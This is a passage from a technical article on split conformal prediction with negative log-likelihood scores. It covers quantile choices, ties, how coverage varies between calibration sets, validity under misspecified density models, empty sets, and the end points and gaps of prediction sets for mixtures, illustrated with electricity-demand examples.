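A popular recipe combines the level k/n with the method "higher", which moves up to the next score whenever the position is not a whole number. Counted from zero, the position is k − k/n, so the recipe returns the (k+1)-th score whenever k is less than n. With 20 points this is the largest score, and marginal coverage is 95.2% instead of 90.5%. With 100 points it is the 92nd score, with 91.1% coverage. The sets remain valid but are larger than necessary. Using "higher" at the uncorrected level 0.9 is worse because coverage can fall below 90%, depending on n.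 It gives the correct 19th score at n = 20, but at n = 25 it gives the 23rd instead of the 24th, and coverage is 88.5%.

The method "inverted_cdf" at level k/n returns the k-th score. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (Le Bars and Humbert, 2025) uses the same definition of an empirical quantile for its threshold, which is the smallest value t such that at least a fraction (1−α)(n+1)/n of the calibration scores are at or below t. "inverted_cdf" is also the only NumPy quantile method that accepts weights, which are useful when future data differ from the calibration data.

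If k exceeds n, then k/n exceeds 1, and NumPy does not accept it as a quantile level. Some programs avoid the error by capping the level at 1, which silently replaces an infinite threshold with the largest calibration score. With eight calibration points, marginal coverage is then 88.9% whether the target is 90% or 99%.

If the score is the density itself, the threshold is the k-th largest density, or the (n+1−k)-th smallest. With 100 points and α = 0.1, it is the 10th smallest density, and the prediction set contains every outcome whose density is at least that high. If n+1−k is zero, the set is the whole outcome space.

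### Tied scores

A binned density can produce equal scores, which are rare when the density varies continuously with the outcome. Suppose a model gives every day the same six bins of electricity demand, each 1 GW wide, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.17, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and that these probabilities are correct. The only possible scores are 0.92, 1.20, 1.77, 2.81, 3.22 and 3.51. About 87% of calibration scores are 1.77 or lower, and about 93% are 2.81 or lower, so with a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the threshold is 2.81. The prediction set consists of the four most likely bins and has 93% coverage, and more calibration data does not bring the coverage closer to 90%.

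Ties never push marginal coverage below k/(n+1). If tied scores are ordered at random, every rank of the new score is equally likely. A new score with a rank of at most k is covered. A score with a higher rank is also covered if it equals q̂, which adds coverage. The condition must be s(x,y) ≤ q̂, because testing s(x,y) < q̂ would leave out the fourth bin in the example and reduce coverage to 87%.

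The upper bound does change. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is at most k/(n+1) plus the probability that the new score equals at least one calibration score. In the example a tie is almost certain, so this bound is useless. They also give a bound that depends only on ties at the threshold. It equals 1−α plus the expected share of all n+1 scores that equal the (1−α)-quantile of those scores. In the example that share is about 6%, which limits coverage to about 96%.

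Random tie-breaking makes coverage exactly 1−α. For a candidate outcome y at a new input x, let G be the number of calibration scores greater than s(x,y) and E the number equal to it. The user draws a random number u between 0 and 1, usually one for all candidates at that input, and computes

p(y) = (G + u(E+1)) / (n+1)

The prediction set contains every y with p(y) > α. In the binned example, p(y) for the fourth bin is about 0.07 + 0.06u, which exceeds 0.1 when u is above 0.5. Half of the sets include this bin, so coverage is 87% plus half of 6%, or 90%.

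This method also removes the excess coverage caused by rounding k up. With eight untied calibration scores and α = 0.1, an outcome that scores higher than all eight has p(y) = u/9, which exceeds 0.1 only when u is above 0.9. The user therefore returns the whole outcome space for one new case in ten and uses the largest calibration score as the threshold for the rest.

The disadvantage is that two users with the same model, data and input can obtain different sets. This is hard to justify to someone who must act on a forecast, and slightly high coverage is often preferable. A finer density may avoid the problem. Interpolating between bins, as Guha and colleagues do, gives most outcomes different scores.

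### How coverage varies between calibration sets

For a user who calibrates once and applies the same threshold to many new cases, what matters is coverage given the calibration set.

For independent data without ties, this coverage has a known distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that a new score is at most t. Coverage given the calibration set is then F(q̂). If we apply F to each calibration score, we get n independent values that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and their order is the same as that of the scores. F(q̂) is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform values. It is at most t exactly when at least k of the n values are at most t, so

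P(coverage ≤ t) = P(Binomial(n, t) ≥ k)

where Binomial(n, t) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability t. This is the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), in agreement with the rank argument, and its variance is k(n+1−k)/((n+1)²(n+2)). Neither the density model nor the distribution of the data affects it.

The result predates conformal prediction. Wilks showed in 1941 that the coverage of an interval between two order statistics has the same distribution for every continuous population, as Hulsman (2022) recounts in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. Hulsman also proves that, with ties, the probability that coverage falls below any given level is no greater than under the Beta distribution.

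The following table gives the spread for α = 0.1. The last column, from Hulsman's calculations, is the coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach or exceed.

| n | k | Standard deviation of coverage | Reached by 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 points | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.95 points | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 0.30 points | 89.5% |

At n = 100, about 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 5.5% give coverage below 85%. Large shortfalls are more likely with smaller sets. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work through an example with n = 30 and k = 28, where coverage is below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%.

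Because all new cases share one threshold, misses tend to occur together. With nine calibration points and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest score, and each new case has a 10% chance of a miss. Two new cases are both misses 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% if misses were independent, because an unusually low threshold affects both cases.

A threshold can also be too high, which makes the sets larger than necessary. Le Bars and Humbert study intervals of constant width around a fixed prediction function. They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the calibrated interval is no longer than the shortest such interval with coverage 1−α + (1−α)/n + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that coverage is 94.4%. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the Beta distribution gives a tighter bound, with 95% of calibration sets of this size giving coverage below about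 91.5%.

The binomial count also helps predict the size of the prediction sets before calibration. The threshold is at least r exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below r. Dhillon and colleagues use the probability of this event to derive a formula for the expected set size, and show how to estimate that size from a single sample. A company could then tell a customer how large the sets are likely to be for the customer's α and number of calibration points.

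The Beta distribution of coverage given the calibration set requires more than exchangeability of the calibration cases and one new case. Suppose a population consists of 101 days, and the user draws 100 of them at random for calibration. The marginal coverage for the remaining day is 91/101, but coverage given the calibration set is either 0% or 100%, because only one day is left and the prediction set either contains its outcome or does not. Independence is sufficient for the Beta distribution but not necessary. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marques that long-run coverage has the same Beta distribution if the new cases continue indefinitely and are exchangeable with the calibration cases. This holds because an unlimited exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a distribution that was itself chosen at random, and coverage has the same Beta distribution whichever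 one was chosen.

### Choosing the size of the calibration set

The standard deviation of coverage is roughly √(α(1−α)/n), so halving it takes four times as many calibration points. A user can calculate the required number from the Beta distribution of coverage, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does with the inverse cumulative distribution function. With a 90% target, the user needs about 650 points for 95% of calibration sets to give at least 88% coverage, and about four times as many for at least 89%.

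Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the probability of coverage being Δ or more below the target is at most exp(−2nΔ²). This bound is easy to compute but loose. To keep the chance of coverage below 85% under 5%, it requires about 600 points, although the exact probability has already fallen to 5.5% with 100 points.

### Securing coverage with high confidence

Instead of collecting more data, the user can raise k. Suppose the aim is at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. Coverage falls below 90% when q̂ is below the true 90% quantile of the scores, and this happens when at least k calibration scores lie below that quantile. Each score does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The required index is therefore the smallest k for which

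P(Binomial(n, 0.9) ≥ k) ≤ 0.05

Statisticians call the resulting set a tolerance region. In Hulsman's table, up to 4 scores may lie above the threshold when n = 100, so k is 96, and up to 84 when n = 1,000, so k is 916.

| n | Standard k | k for 90% coverage with 95% confidence | Marginal coverage at the higher k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 29 | 96.7% |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 91.5% |
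| 10,000 | 9,001 | 9,050 | 90.5% |

A finite threshold that gives 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 29 calibration points. The highest finite threshold is the largest score, which lies below the true 90% quantile only if all n scores do. The probability of this is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for n = 28 and 4.7% for n = 29. With 28 points or fewer, the user must set the threshold to infinity. At the same confidence, the minimum is 59 points for 95% coverage and 299 for 99% coverage.

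The higher index makes the sets larger, especially when n is small. In the earlier example, where the model gives demand a standard deviation of 1 GW but the true standard deviation is 2 GW, the standard threshold typically produces a set that extends about 3.3 GW on either side of the mean. Ensuring 90% coverage with 95% confidence increases this distance to about 3.9 GW for 100 calibration points, but only to about 3.4 GW for 1,000.

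Raising k is equivalent to running the ordinary procedure with a smaller α. With 100 calibration points, α = 0.05 also gives k = 96, so the set with 95% nominal coverage is the same as the set chosen to have at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The actual confidence is 97.6%, because k must be a whole number and k = 95 gives slightly less than 95% confidence.

The better index depends on how the user will apply the threshold. If a grid operator recalibrates every month with new data and the cases remain exchangeable, the standard k is appropriate because coverage will average out over many calibration sets. If one calibration has to serve for years, an unlucky threshold would affect every forecast in that time, so the wider sets from a larger index may be justified.

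## Why marginal coverage holds for any density model

The rank argument assumes that the n calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable. They are exchangeable even if the fitted density model that produces them is badly wrong, because training finishes before calibration starts. From then on, the model is a fixed rule that assigns a score to each pair of input and outcome.

### From exchangeable cases to exchangeable scores

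Let z₁, …, zₙ be the calibration cases, each a pair of input and outcome, and let zₙ₊₁ be the new case with its true outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues begin by treating the training set as given. The fitted density f̂ is then a fixed function, and so is the score s = −log f̂. If the n+1 cases are exchangeable given the training set, the list

(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ₊₁)

has the same joint distribution as any reordering of it. Scoring the cases and then reordering the scores gives the same result as reordering the cases and then scoring them. The list of scores

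(s(z₁), s(z₂), …, s(zₙ₊₁))

therefore also has the same joint distribution in every order. By the rank argument, the new score is at or below q̂ with probability at least 1−α, and this is exactly the event that the prediction set contains the true outcome.

Replacing the model with a worse one changes all n+1 scores and usually their order, but the new case is still equally likely to hold any position in the sorted list. This is true for each training set separately, so a training run that produces a poor model does not lower marginal coverage.

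The proof does not require f̂ to be close to the true density, integrate to one, maximise the likelihood or improve with more data. Even a network with random weights gives a valid score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states the theorem for an arbitrary score function. As *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) points out, computing the threshold requires only the scores, not the model that produced them.

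The condition on the training set is also weak. It holds if the training set is independent of the other cases, or if all the data, including the training set, are exchangeable. For example, random draws without replacement from a finite population are exchangeable but not independent, because a case drawn for training cannot appear in the calibration set. The remaining cases are still exchangeable given the training set.

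The training data can even come from a different distribution than the calibration and test data. A grid operator with little data could train on a neighbouring country's electricity demand and calibrate on days from its own grid. The density would probably fit less well and the prediction sets would be larger, but the sets would still have valid marginal coverage for new days that are exchangeable with the calibration days.

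### Modelling choices that break the argument

The score function can be complicated. Separate models for weekdays and weekends still form a single function, because the day of the week is part of the input. However, the user must apply the same function to the calibration cases and the new case. Calibrating a full network and then deploying a compressed copy with slightly different densities violates this requirement. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the cases processed together, can also violate it if the user leaves it in training mode. A case's score then depends on the other cases in its batch, so a new case processed alone gets a different score from the one it would get in a calibration batch.

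The way the user splits the data can also break the argument. Suppose a model predicts the demand of individual households, and the user splits the meter readings at random. Most households will have readings in both the training and calibration sets, and the model may have learned their habits. A household that joins the network later has no readings in the training set, so its scores tend to be higher than the calibration scores. Keeping all of a household's readings in the same set avoids this difference.

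As Liang and colleagues explain, selecting the model with the calibration data also breaks the argument, because those cases influence the choice and the new case does not. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* calculates how much coverage the reuse of calibration cases can cost. Suppose the user has fitted the score to u of the calibration cases, the other f cases are fresh, and the threshold is the r-th smallest of all u+f scores. The worst-case coverage is

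(r − u)/(f + 1)

or zero if r is less than u. In the worst case, the fitted score gives the reused cases the u smallest values, so the r-th smallest score overall is only the (r−u)-th smallest among the fresh cases. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the standard index is 91. Reusing 10 cases lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90.1% to 89.0%, and reusing 50 lowers it to 80.4%. In the second case, taking the 96th score would restore the guarantee. If the user has fitted the score to all 100 cases, only an infinite threshold is safe.

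A score can depend on the calibration data without losing coverage if it treats the n calibration cases and the new case alike. Full conformal prediction meets this condition by refitting the model to all n+1 cases, once for each candidate outcome of the new case.

Tuning a model can easily break this symmetry. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) gives the example of the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients. If the user tunes the penalty on the observed cases alone and then runs full conformal prediction, the guarantee no longer applies. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem as long as the tuning uses only the training set.

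### A badly wrong model

Suppose the outcome is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 at every input, but the model always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's own 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645 and contains only about 24% of outcomes.

The NLL score under this model is 0.92 + y²/2, so it increases with the outcome's distance from zero. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the threshold is about 16.4, and the prediction set contains every outcome within 5.56 of zero. About 90% of outcomes fall in this range, although the model's probability of an outcome outside it is only about one in 38 million.

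The set is 11.1 units long, while the shortest interval with 90% coverage, from −0.29 to 6.29, is 6.6 units long. Much of the extra length is below −1, where the set extends for 4.6 units but contains only about 2% of outcomes. Nearly all the misses are outcomes above 5.56.

The following table compares several models for the same outcomes. Every conformal set in it has 90% coverage.

| Model's density | Coverage of its own 90% interval | Conformal set | Length |
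|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 2²), correct | 90% | −0.29 to 6.29 | 6.6 |
| N(3, 1²) | 59% | −0.29 to 6.29 | 6.6 |
| N(0, 2²) | 56% | −5.56 to 5.56 | 11.1 |
| N(0, 1²) | 24% | −5.56 to 5.56 | 11.1 |
| N(100, 1²) | 0% | 0.44 to 199.56 | 199.1 |

As in the electricity example, calibration fully corrects a standard deviation that is wrong but constant, because such an error does not affect the ranking of outcomes. Calibration cannot move the centre of the set, so an error in the mean makes the set longer. If the true spread varied with the input, a model that got the variation wrong would also produce sets larger than necessary on average.

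These figures are for a very large calibration set. With 99 calibration points, the N(0, 1²) model still has a marginal coverage of exactly 90%, but the distance from zero to the edge of the prediction set varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.34.

### Simulations with Dirichlet regression

Amaral, Cabezas and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Compositional Data*, tested the NLL score on outcomes that consist of shares adding up to one, such as the proportions of a plant's mass in its leaves, stem and roots. They fitted a Dirichlet regression, which predicts the mean share μ_j of each part and a precision φ that is larger when the shares vary less. With Γ denoting the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, the score is

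s(x,y) = −log Γ(φ) + Σ_j log Γ(μ_jφ) − Σ_j (μ_jφ − 1) log y_j

Amaral and colleagues repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each time, they generated 1,000 cases, used 700 for training and 300 for calibration, and tested the 90% prediction set on one new case. Each outcome consisted of three shares, so the possible values form a triangle. The size of a set is the percentage of the triangle's area it covers.

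In 12 scenarios, the data came from a Dirichlet regression, so the fitted model was correct, and coverage ranged from 89.3% to 91.4%. In eight others, the model was wrong, and coverage ranged from 89.5% to 91.3%. With 1,000 new cases per scenario, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so chance alone can explain these deviations from 90%.

Half of the misspecified scenarios used a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions in which the inputs had opposite effects, so the shares could cluster in two places. The other half used a logistic-normal distribution, which transforms two positively correlated normal variables into three shares. A Dirichlet distribution cannot reproduce this correlation. The table shows results for these scenarios and four of the correctly specified ones.

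| Data | Variability | Coverage, 2 inputs | Area, 2 inputs | Coverage, 6 inputs | Area, 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet (correct model) | high | 90.3% | 23.4% | 90.1% | 24.7% |
| Dirichlet (correct model) | low | 90.1% | 5.1% | 90.5% | 5.4% |
| Mixture | high | 89.5% | 55.8% | 90.6% | 49.0% |
| Mixture | low | 91.1% | 41.8% | 90.3% | 34.0% |
| Logistic-normal | high | 91.3% | 23.8% | 89.8% | 24.5% |
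| Logistic-normal | low | 90.9% | 5.4% | 90.2% | 5.2% |

The logistic-normal data were about as variable as the Dirichlet data, and the sets were about the same size, so this misspecification seems to have had little effect on their size. The mixture sets were much larger, but even the correct density would have produced larger sets because the mixture outcomes are more spread out. The simulations did not include sets from the correct mixture density, so they do not show how much of the increase comes from the wrong model.

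A comparison with another score gives some evidence that the wrong density affected the size of the NLL sets. Amaral and colleagues also tested a score that converts each share to a normal scale using its predicted distribution and takes the largest deviation. In all 12 correctly specified scenarios, the NLL sets had a smaller average area than this score's sets. In the two low-variability mixture scenarios, the NLL sets were slightly larger, at 41.8% against 40.7% and 34.0% against 33.4%.

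The results were similar for real data on 500 plants of two grass species. A residual plot indicated that the Dirichlet regression fitted poorly, but the NLL sets had 91.2% coverage and an average area of 3.7%.

Amaral and colleagues also tested a faster approximation, which had coverage of about 93% to 96% in both the correct and the misspecified scenarios. The exact NLL set has a curved boundary with no simple formula, so they enclosed it in a polytope, a shape with flat sides. They found the smallest value each share takes in the exact set, then kept every outcome whose shares are all at or above these minimums. With three shares, the result is a triangle around the curved set. The triangle contains the exact set and the corners outside it, so its coverage is the exact set's 90% plus the probability that an outcome falls in the corners.

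This extra coverage appears to come from the shape of the enclosure, since it is just as large when the model is correct. They instead interpret it as a sign of robustness to a wrong model. In one correctly specified scenario with high variability, the triangles covered 69% of the possible area on average, compared with 5.4% for the exact sets. The mean of one share was only 0.049 in that scenario, so μ_jφ was often below one. When this happens, their algorithm sets all the minimums to zero and returns every possible outcome.

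### Intervals that rely on the model

A Bayesian 90% prediction interval contains 90% of the model's predictive probability given the observed data. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) contrasts this with long-run coverage, the probability that the interval contains the outcome when both the data and the new case come from the true distribution. The interval from −1.645 to 1.645 in the earlier example holds 90% of the probability under N(0, 1²), but its long-run coverage is 24%. Bayesian intervals reach 90% long-run coverage when the model and prior are right, but can fall far from it otherwise. If the user scores cases with a Bayesian predictive density and applies split conformal prediction, marginal coverage holds for any model and prior.

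Fong and Holmes compared Bayesian and conformal intervals on data from 442 diabetes patients, with a target coverage of 80%. They fitted a Bayesian linear regression with two priors for the noise level. With a reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals had 80.6% coverage and an average length of 1.84 standard deviations of the outcome. With a prior that strongly favoured very low noise, coverage fell to 56.3% and average length to 1.14. The corresponding conformal intervals had 80.8% and 80.9% coverage, with an average length of 1.87 in both cases. The prior mainly affected a noise level shared by all patients, which would explain why it barely changed the ranking of outcomes. The wrong standard deviation in the N(3, 1²) example likewise did not matter. These were full conformal intervals, but the ranking works the same way in split conformal prediction.

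The Bayesian intervals can also be too wide. In a simulation with five groups, Fong and Holmes's model assumed the same noise level in every group, although the true levels differed. Its 80% intervals had 52% coverage in the noisiest group and 100% in the least noisy one.

A maximum likelihood interval that inserts the estimated parameters into the density also ignores the error in those estimates. For example, suppose the data are normal and the user estimates the mean and standard deviation from 10 observations. An interval of 1.645 estimated standard deviations on either side of the estimated mean has about 83% coverage instead of 90%. With 100 observations, coverage is 89.3%. If the data are not normal, more observations may not bring it to 90%.

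When the model is right, an interval based on it can be shorter than a conformal interval and can have the stated coverage at every input, as the classical regression interval does. Fong and Holmes find the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully, because it gives a probability for the particular data observed. They recommend reporting both intervals and using the difference between them as an informal check on the model. A large difference is a warning, but similar intervals do not show that the model is right, because errors in opposite directions at different inputs can cancel out. Some settings require long-run coverage. Deliu and Liseo give the example of clinical trials overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration, which must control long-run error rates explicitly even when their design is Bayesian.

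### What still depends on the model and the data

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction is model-agnostic, but the size of the prediction sets depends heavily on the model. Eck and Crawford cite Cortés-Ciriano and Bender's complaint that conformal intervals in regression are often too large to be informative.

Eck and Crawford also show the benefit of a correct parametric model for one of their methods, which calibrates separately within small regions of the input space. With one or two inputs, the difference between the method's prediction sets and the shortest possible ones shrinks like √(log n/n), where n here is the total number of observations. For a kernel density estimate with two inputs, the rate is (log n/n)^(1/5). Ignoring constant factors, these expressions are about 0.03 and 0.25 at n = 10,000.

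Prior knowledge can also reduce the size of the sets. Deliu and Liseo describe a result by Hoff for full conformal prediction with a Bayesian predictive density as the score. Under certain conditions, this method gives the smallest expected set size, averaged over the prior, among all methods with at least the same coverage. A poor prior makes the sets larger without affecting their validity.

The guarantee also allows coverage to vary across inputs, as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) illustrates with a score that ignores changes in spread. The guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. For example, if a new electricity tariff shifts demand after calibration, coverage can fall below 90% even if f̂ was exactly right for the earlier days.

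## Turning the threshold into a prediction set

The prediction set contains every outcome y whose predicted density at the new input is at least e^(−q̂), where q̂ is the threshold on the NLL scale. For a normal density, a short formula gives the set. For a mixture, the user has to find the end points numerically. When each case has several outcomes, it is easy to test whether a point belongs to the set but often hard to describe the whole set.

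### The formula for a normal density

Under a normal density, the condition s(x,y) ≤ q̂ is

log(σ̂√(2π)) + (y−μ̂)²/(2σ̂²) ≤ q̂

Moving the logarithm to the right, multiplying by 2σ̂² and taking the square root gives the interval

μ̂ ± σ̂√(2(q̂ − log(σ̂√(2π))))

If the quantity under the root is negative, no outcome satisfies the condition, so the set is empty. This happens when the peak of the density, 1/(σ̂√(2π)), is below e^(−q̂).

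For q̂ = 2.0, the density cut-off is 0.135 per GW. The following table gives the interval's half-width for several values of σ̂.

| σ̂ (GW) | Peak density (per GW) | Half-width (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.47 |
| 1.79 | 0.22 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.76 |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| 2.95 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | no set |

The half-width first rises with σ̂ and then falls, reaching zero at σ̂ = e^q̂/√(2π), which is about 2.95 here. Setting the derivative of the squared half-width to zero puts the maximum at this value divided by √e, or about 1.79, where the half-width equals σ̂. A day with a predicted standard deviation of 2.5 GW therefore gets a slightly narrower interval than a day with 1 GW, although its forecast is much less certain.

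### Why noisier forecasts can get narrower sets

The NLL score tends to produce sets that are short on average, since an interval of a given length covers less probability at a noisy input. Extending an interval by 0.1 GW adds a probability of about 0.1 times the density at its edge. With a single cut-off, this density is the same at the edge of every non-empty set. If the model is correct, moving a little length from one input to another therefore cannot increase average coverage.

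Tibshirani and colleagues compare the normal NLL with the scaled residual |y−μ̂|/σ̂, which lacks the log σ̂ term and gives intervals proportional to σ̂. They note that the extra term shrinks the sets at high-variance inputs, which reduces average size at the expense of local coverage. Suppose σ̂ is correct and equals 0.5 GW on half of the days and 2 GW on the other half. With a large calibration set and 90% marginal coverage, the two scores give these interval lengths:

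| Score | Length at σ̂ = 0.5 | Length at σ̂ = 2 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2.16 GW | 5.50 GW | 3.83 GW |
| Scaled residual | 1.64 GW | 6.58 GW | 4.11 GW |

The NLL intervals are about 7% shorter on average, but they cover fewer outcomes on the noisy days.

The threshold also limits the size of the prediction set under any density model. The density is at least e^(−q̂) everywhere in the set, and its integral over the set cannot exceed one, so the set's total length is at most e^q̂. For q̂ = 2.0 the limit is 7.39 GW, however uncertain the forecast. With a normal density, the longest possible interval is 3.58 GW, less than half the limit.

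### What an empty set means

An empty set means that every possible outcome would score above the threshold, not that no outcome is possible. With 99 calibration days and α = 0.1, any level of demand would then have a higher NLL than at least 90 of those days. Fong and Holmes cite the interpretation that an empty set means the method cannot make a prediction at the desired confidence level.

An empty set always misses the true outcome, but the coverage guarantee already counts these misses. If 4% of new cases receive empty sets and marginal coverage is 90%, coverage among the other cases is 0.90/0.96, or about 94%. Fong and Holmes give an extreme example from two-class classification of breast cancer data, using full conformal prediction with a target of 80%. Almost 19% of the sets were empty and none contained both labels, so empty sets accounted for nearly all of the 20% of misses that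 the target permits. Other conformal methods can also return empty sets. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) shows that empty sets do not invalidate the guarantee of the jackknife+, which refits the model leaving out one point at a time.

Empty sets are more common when the target coverage is low. Suppose a correct normal model predicts a standard deviation of 1 GW on every calibration day, and the calibration set is large. A new day then receives an empty set only if its predicted standard deviation exceeds 3.87 GW for a 90% target, or 1.26 GW for a 50% target. In a simulated example with two outcomes, Dheur and colleagues found that the density-based sets at one of the noisier inputs were empty at the 20% and 40% levels but not at 80%.

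### What to do with an empty set

The simplest option is to report the empty set as an alarm, along with the model's mean and standard deviation. This leaves coverage unchanged. The user can estimate how often the alarm will occur from inputs alone, because it depends only on the peak density at each input. The user can also report the smallest α at which the set becomes empty, which Fong and Holmes, citing earlier work, call the credibility. It equals (k+1)/(n+1), where k is the number of the n calibration scores that are at least as large as the NLL at the mode, the outcome with the highest density. If four of 99 scores are that large, the credibility is 0.05. The alarm detects wide forecasts, so it can miss an unfamiliar input if an overconfident model predicts a narrow density for it.

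Another option is to add the most likely outcome to an empty set. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this for class labels and notes that the coverage guarantee still holds, because it holds with the empty sets and enlarging a set cannot reduce coverage. Adding a label usually raises coverage, since the label has positive probability. In regression, adding a single value such as 30 GW leaves coverage unchanged, because that value has probability zero under a continuous distribution. A set containing only that value also misleadingly suggests certainty on the most uncertain days.

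Adding an interval around the mode is more useful. *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation* (2024) sets a minimum radius for its prediction ellipsoids, and notes that a small minimum barely affects their average volume. The resulting set may still rarely contain the actual demand. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 4 GW, an interval of 0.5 GW on either side of the mean contains it only 10% of the time. The model's own 90% interval, 6.58 GW on either side, would contain demand on 90% of such days if the model is right, and marginal coverage would then exceed the target.

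Sadinle and colleagues describe two similar remedies for classification. One fills the empty sets with the predictions of an ordinary classifier, and the other gradually lowers the probability cut-offs until no set is empty. The second method has a separate cut-off for each class, so it can lower one without lowering the rest. Regression with the NLL score has only one threshold, so raising it enlarges every set. For the set at σ̂ = 4 GW to include even the mean, q̂ would have to rise from 2.0 to 2.31. This would widen the interval for σ̂ = 1 GW from ±1.47 to ±1.67 and increase coverage at the other inputs too.

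The user can also change the score, which the ellipsoid paper describes as mathematically sounder than setting a minimum radius. For example, the user can subtract the NLL at the mode from the NLL of the outcome. The new score is zero at the mode and positive wherever the density is lower, so the set always contains the mode. For a normal density, this score gives the same sets as the scaled residual. The marginal guarantee still holds if the user recomputes the threshold from the new scores. The change distributes coverage differently across inputs and usually makes the sets longer on average, as in the example with two kinds of days.

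### Finding the end points for a mixture

The density of a mixture can cross the cut-off several times, and there is no general formula for the crossing points. The user can find them in three steps:

1. Compute the NLL on a grid of outcomes that includes the mean of every component.
2. Find neighbouring grid points where one score is above q̂ and the other is at or below it.
3. Locate each crossing by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between the two points.

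Twenty halvings reduce an interval of 0.1 GW to about 10⁻⁷ GW. The grid spacing should be smaller than the smallest component standard deviation so that the search does not miss a narrow range.

It also has to extend far enough. If a mixture of K components has density of at least e^(−q̂) at some outcome, at least one weighted component must contribute e^(−q̂)/K or more. The whole set therefore lies within the intervals

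μ_j ± σ_j√(2(q̂ + log K + log π_j − log(σ_j√(2π))))

where π_j is the weight of component j. A component for which the root is undefined contributes no interval.

If the predicted density is a one-dimensional mixture of K normal densities, the prediction set has at most K separate ranges. Each range contains at least one peak of the density, and *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) cites a theorem that such a mixture has at most K peaks, even if the variances differ.

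The earlier forecast for a grid with a large smelter has weight 0.6 on a mean of 30 GW and weight 0.4 on a mean of 33 GW, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW. For q̂ = 2.5, the prediction set consists of two ranges, 29.06 to 30.94 GW and 32.18 to 33.82 GW. If q̂ were 4.75 or higher, the two ranges would join. If it were below 1.14, only the range around 30 GW would remain, and below 0.74 the set would be empty.

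Some density models make the search unnecessary. For a binned density, the set is every bin whose density reaches the cut-off. If the density is linear between grid points, as in the method of Guha and colleagues, the points where it crosses the cut-off can be found by solving linear equations. *Conformalized Deep Splines for Optimal and Efficient Prediction Sets* (2023) uses piecewise polynomial densities, for which the equations are linear or quadratic when the pieces have degree one or two. In its experiments, the negative-density score, which is equivalent to the NLL, gave the smallest average set sizes.

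### When to keep the gaps

A gap in the prediction set is useful when it separates outcomes that call for different actions. *Smoothing-Based Conformal Prediction for Balancing Efficiency and Interpretability* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disease that may progress quickly or end in a long recovery. Two time ranges are more informative to the doctor than one broad range that also includes the unlikely times between them. The two ranges in the smelter example are useful to the grid operator for the same reason.

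Other gaps come from errors in the estimated density. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* compares a wind-speed forecast of 10 to 20 m/s with one made up of four ranges, two of which are only 0.04 m/s apart. A wind farm operator could not tell whether such gaps are real or a result of overfitting. Gaps also make it more work to find the worst case in the set, because the operator has to search each range separately. A user can reasonably keep a gap that is wide, has a known cause and also appears when they refit the model with a different random seed.

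The easiest way to remove gaps is to return the convex hull, which in one dimension is the interval from the lowest to the highest point of the set. Coverage cannot fall because the hull contains the original set. In the smelter example, the hull runs from 29.06 to 33.82 GW and is 35% longer than the two ranges together. If the model is correct, the extra length raises the probability of containing the outcome from 92.4% to 96.2%.

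The user can avoid this excess coverage by calibrating the hulls themselves. The score of an outcome is then the lowest NLL threshold at which the hull contains it. Outcomes inside a gap get lower scores than before, so the new threshold is never higher than the original one. The coverage guarantee still holds, as it does for any fixed score.

Zheng and colleagues instead smooth the density before calibration. They take its Fourier transform, dampen the high frequencies with a Gaussian filter and transform back. This is equivalent to averaging the density over nearby outcomes with normal weights. For a mixture of normals, this adds the square of the smoothing width to each component's variance.

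The method builds on CD-split, which groups similar inputs and calculates a separate threshold for each group. It was tested on simulated data with many peaks, with random forests used to estimate the density. The table gives the results for fixed smoothing widths.

| Smoothing width | Coverage | Average length | Average number of ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CD-split) | 91.1% | 21.8 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 89.4% | 16.2 | 2.51 |
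| 1.5 | 89.2% | 16.1 | 1.99 |
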